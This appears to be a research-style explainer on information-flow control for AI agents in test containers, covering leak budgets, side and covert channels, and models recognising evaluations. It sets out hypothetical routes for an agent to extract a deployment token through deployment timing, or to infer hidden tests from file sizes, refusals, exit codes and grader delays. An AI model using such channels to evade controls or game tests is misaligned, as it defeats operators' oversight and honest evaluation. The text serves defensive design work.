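If an agent reads 64 bytes of secret data and sends two requests of 50 bytes each, it can leak at most min(64, 100) = 64 bytes. A limit of 50 bytes per request would let the agent leak all 64 bytes, but a limit of 50 bytes for the whole session would not. An operator can also cap the total amount of secret data the agent reads, which limits both what it learns and what it can leak. The researchers have not yet built this part of their system.

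The total has to include information passed through other agents and saved files. Otherwise, an agent could get around its allowance by starting 20 child agents, each allowed one yes-or-no answer, or by leaving notes for a later session with a new allowance. Eisenach and colleagues therefore count messages between agents toward the total and record which secret data went into each saved file.

A system can allow more questions if it tracks what the answers reveal together. *ANOSY* (2022) calculates what the asker could know after each answer and stops answering when that knowledge would break the policy. In 20 runs of an advertising example, the simplest version answered at least three questions in every run but reached a sixth in only two. A version that tracked the asker's knowledge more precisely answered up to 14.

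A fixed allowance is easier to set up. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes one for students, who may submit a limited number of attempts to a server that holds hidden tests. The server returns coarse results, such as a range of scores, and never the errors on individual tests. An operator could do the same for the example container by keeping the grading program outside it. Ten replies, each giving one of four score ranges, would release at most 10 × log₂ 4 = 20 bits.

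Roy's compiler would need a much larger allowance. An 80-character line drawn from 95 possible characters can carry up to 80 × log₂ 95, or about 526 bits, so 100 error messages that each quote one line could release up to about 52,600 bits. Real source code is more predictable and carries less, but the agent would still have 100 lines of the protected files. If the broker returned only one of 50 error types and one of 2,000 line numbers, each reply would carry at most 17 bits. The agent would know where the build failed and the type of error, but would have to find the cause without seeing the protected line.

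## What an agent can still learn when every label is enforced

The limits above apply to answers that a program returns on purpose. An agent can also learn from a file's size, a refusal or a delay. Suppose the operator of the example container has labelled every source correctly, the agent's clearance is {}, and the harness runs every check. The agent can't read the scenario name, the token, the grading log or the reference answers, but it can still learn some of their contents.

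### Names, sizes and dates

An agent can list a folder to see the names, sizes and modification dates of its files without opening them, and a system that labels only file contents will allow this. Suppose `/mnt/reference` holds corrected copies of the booking service's 30 source files, and 29 of them are exactly as long as the versions in `/work` while one is 61 bytes longer. The agent can infer that this file probably contains the fault and that the correction may be short.

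Compilers also copy metadata into the programs they build. In Roy's case, the compiled program contains the names of routines in the protected files and, if built with debugging information, file paths and line numbers. Omitting the debugging information and stripping the names reduces the leak to the models' numerical constants, though Roy notes that someone could still reverse-engineer the program.

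Tether deals with part of this problem by giving a file's contents, location and size separate labels. If the agent looks up a file's size, Tether adds the size's label to the context label. When a process creates a file, Tether gives the file's name the labels of everything the process has read, because the name might encode that data. For example, if a script reads the grading log and creates an empty file called `/tmp/leap-day`, the name gets the label {eval}.

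This protection has gaps. Any attribute that no rule covers gets a default label, which is Public in the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested. With that default, an operator who labels only the contents of the reference answers leaves their sizes readable. Deleting a file also resets all its labels to the lowest level. A script could copy the log to a scratch file, then delete some harmless file only if the log mentions leap days. Under the published rules, the agent could apparently find out whether it does by checking if the harmless file still exists.

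The best defense is to leave the folder out of the container. If a program needs the folder, the operator can restrict the listing as well as the files, as Flume does by protecting file names with the folder's label. Commands that search the whole disk will then fail or raise the context label. Using neutral names, identical dates and padding to a common size instead avoids that problem but takes more preparation.

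### Errors and refusals

When a Linux command finishes, it returns an exit status, a number from 0 to 255 that normally indicates whether it succeeded. If the harness withholds the output of a command that has read the grading log but still reports the exit status, the agent can learn up to 8 bits about the log. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which a program fails only when a secret meets some condition, so each run reveals one bit. It recommends returning success and failure in the same kind of record, and making both take the same steps and the same time. The record must also carry the secret's label, or the agent can read the result from it.

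A refusal can reveal that something exists. If `/mnt/reference/leap-day.py` produces "permission denied" and an invented name produces "no such file", the agent knows that the first file exists. If the folder contains one file named after one of eight possible scenarios, the agent needs at most seven attempts to identify it.

Tether's refusals can reveal more, because Tether runs a command before deciding whether to permit it. Suppose a script reads the log, then writes a file to a protected system folder if the log mentions leap days and to `/tmp` otherwise. The tested policy refuses the first write and permits the second. Sistla and colleagues proved that a refused action leaves every label unchanged, and the permitted write doesn't raise the context label either. The agent therefore seems to learn one bit about the log without any change to its context label. Tether could close this gap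 by adding the labels of everything the command read to the context label, whether or not it permits the command, but the agent could then lose access to its sinks because of a command that never took effect.

An explanation reveals more than a bare refusal. When FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), blocks an email, it tells the agent that the message would send out sensitive data influenced by untrusted input. This does little harm if the agent has already read the data. But if the harness refuses to open a log "because it has the label eval", the agent learns that it is probably being tested, which the operator may have wanted to hide.

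Refusals are still worth explaining because explanations help agents comply and recover. In the ActPlane tests by Zheng and colleagues, agents complied after 97.7% of detected violations when they received an explanation, and after 31.4% when they didn't. Other studies found smaller benefits. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions with explanations and 5.5% without, and explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. *MetaPermit* (2026) compared structured explanations with a generic message and with silence in 70 cases chosen to trigger refusals. Structured explanations improved recovery, but the generic message was apparently no better than silence. Agents still completed the user's task in 32.5% of the cases with a generic denial and 34.9% of those with a silent one.

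The results probably differ because explanations help most when the agent can do something about the refusal. Many of ActPlane's rules concern procedures, such as running the tests before saving a change, and an agent that learns the rule can follow it. Nothing the agent does will entitle it to read the grading log, so explaining that refusal reveals a lot without helping much. An operator could fully explain refusals caused by a skipped procedure and answer every forbidden read with "no such file". But that answer is false, and an honest agent may waste time looking for a file it knows the service needs.

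Showing the agent the labels causes a similar problem, because a label may depend on a secret. LLMbda therefore can't guarantee noninterference in general if programs may test labels freely. Garby and colleagues wanted to allow free tests anyway, because a check for untrusted data is of little use in a policy decision if its answer also counts as untrusted.

An agent learns the result of a label test when its request is refused, so the same difficulty affects a harness that reports its decisions. LLMbda's safer tests don't remove this difficulty. If a test's answer carries the label {eval}, the harness can't explain to an agent with clearance {} why its request failed, and if the program stops instead of answering, the agent learns something from the stop.

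### The confinement problem and covert channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program's owner getting the data. Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the owner can open. Others are harder to notice, such as encoding data in the bill for the program's services. The program could also use a file lock, which prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The program opens the file to signal 1 and closes it to signal 0, and the owner receives the signal by trying to write to the file.

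A program can even signal by varying how heavily it uses the computer, which changes how fast other programs on it run. Lampson called such routes covert channels. Even with interference from other programs, a suitable code can get the message through however small the effect, although it may take a long time.

Later writers use the term more broadly. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* includes channels that use storage, and gives the classic example of a process that fills a table shared by the whole system. A process with a lower clearance can then check whether the table is full.

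In the example container, suppose the agent has a clearance of {cred} and has read `DEPLOY_TOKEN`. It can no longer use the network, but it can still use the deployment tool, and customers can see when a new version of the service appears. The agent could send one bit each minute by either publishing a harmless change or not. Every deployment would pass the label check, and the agent could send the whole 240-bit token in four hours.

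The agent can also receive information that nobody is trying to send. Suppose the operator lets it check whether a repair passes a grading program's hidden tests, and the program stops at the first failed test. Every failed repair gets the same answer, "no", but a slower answer suggests that the repair passed more tests before failing.

Lampson's strictest remedy forbids the confined program to call any other program, which is impractical. A less drastic one, masking, lets the customer decide in advance what goes into each channel. The operating system then makes the program conform, slowing it down if necessary. For the grading program, this could mean always answering after exactly 60 seconds, provided the tests never take longer. A neater solution for the file lock is to give the confined program a copy to read, so the other program can write to the original without being refused.

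Lampson also suggested limiting a channel's capacity, which is easier than closing it. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, takes this approach because covert channels can't all be eliminated. It sends outside requests in batches at fixed times, pads outputs to standard sizes, requires templates for the most sensitive replies and limits how often an agent may make requests. If the deployment tool accepted at most one request an hour, always at the same minute, sending the token by the method above would take ten days. Templates limit another channel that *AgenticOS* lists, in which an agent signals something by choosing among equally acceptable phrasings.

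Several agent systems besides LLMbda and APPA leave these channels out of their guarantees. ActPlane's threat model excludes side channels, and Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy for confidential data in FIDES. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' saved memory, excludes leaks through timing and through whether a program finishes. It also assumes unlimited storage. In a real system with a quota, an error could reveal how much hidden data is stored, so the guarantee depends on the operator preventing this.

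These exclusions are reasonable if the operator is worried about mistakes, since an agent is unlikely to encode a password in deployment times by accident. They matter more if the agent might signal deliberately. The surest protection then is to keep the secret from the agent, which was one reason HiStar's designers gave for having a clearance. But this doesn't prevent the agent from timing other programs, so the grading program still needs a fixed delay or a separate machine.

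### Conclusions drawn from permitted data

A label check can't stop an agent from reasoning. The join of {} and {} is {}, so whatever the agent works out from unrestricted data is also unrestricted, even if it matches a secret exactly. Suppose the fault description mentions customers who can't renew bookings at the end of February, and the code finds the same date next year by adding 365 days. A competent programmer would guess that the hidden tests include 29 February. The operator presumably wants the agent to make this inference, because it is part of repairing the service.

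An agent can use the same ability to work out that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses an existing classification of how models recognise tests: a model may notice a typical format, such as multiple-choice questions, remember a well-known benchmark, or reason about why somebody would have set the task. In the example container, the agent might notice that the service has no customers and that every file dates from the same afternoon.

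Some of the measures that hide the scenario's name could make this easier. A container with a single-commit repository, a random host name and hardly any environment variables looks less like a company's computer than a cluttered machine does. The operator may therefore have to choose between a container that reveals little about the hidden tests and one that looks real.

According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that one Claude model recognised tests far more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards, but mentioned them less often unprompted. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect one.

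The best available response to models recognising tests is to make the tests resemble real work and measure how well that succeeds. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides software for measuring how well a model can recognise tests, without access to the model's internals. It doesn't measure how often a model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested, or how often it acts on the answer.

An agent may also know the answer before it starts. What a model remembers from training has no labels when the model runs in a container, and labelling all of it {eval} would close the submission before the agent had done anything. Rodionov faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed every level of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Because the model is newer than the games and he hadn't tested it on unseen ones, he claims only that it has mastered the public set. ARC-AGI-3 also has secret games for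 this purpose, which are a better remedy than labels as long as they stay unpublished.

### Labels that nobody thought to attach

So far, every label has been correct. But somebody has to choose the labels before the agent starts, usually based on where the data comes from. An item's origin isn't enough to tell whether it gives away the answer, because that depends on what the agent already knows and is trying to find out.

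The experiment name in *CausalGame*, which let agents guess the hidden trap, is a good test of whether anyone could have chosen the right label in advance. Chen and colleagues could have labelled everything from the scenario's definition as restricted. But the agent needed the rest of the reply to see its available design choices, so somebody would have had to review the fields and release the harmless ones. A field called `experiment_name` looks harmless, so the reviewer would have had to check its values and realise that "env_shift" hints at the trap.

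A strict default would therefore have helped by making somebody look at the field, but that person would still have had to decide what to do with it. A reviewer who knew the hidden mechanism and was looking for giveaways might well have caught the name, but a programmer checking for passwords and private data probably wouldn't have.

Task files are harder still, because the operator can't withhold them. Suppose the booking service comes with a file of sample bookings, all for late February and early March 2028. The file belongs to the task, contains nothing private and correctly has the label {}, but an agent that notices the dates can guess the hidden scenario. Labelling the file {eval} would keep it from an agent that needs it to run the service. The operator would do better to add bookings for the rest of the year.

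An operator could look for such giveaways by showing a second model everything the agent may read, listing the eight possible scenarios and asking which one the tests use. If the model is right much more often than one time in eight across many differently prepared containers, something in the permitted files gives the scenario away. The operator can then remove items one at a time to find the source. A more capable agent might still find a clue that the second model missed.
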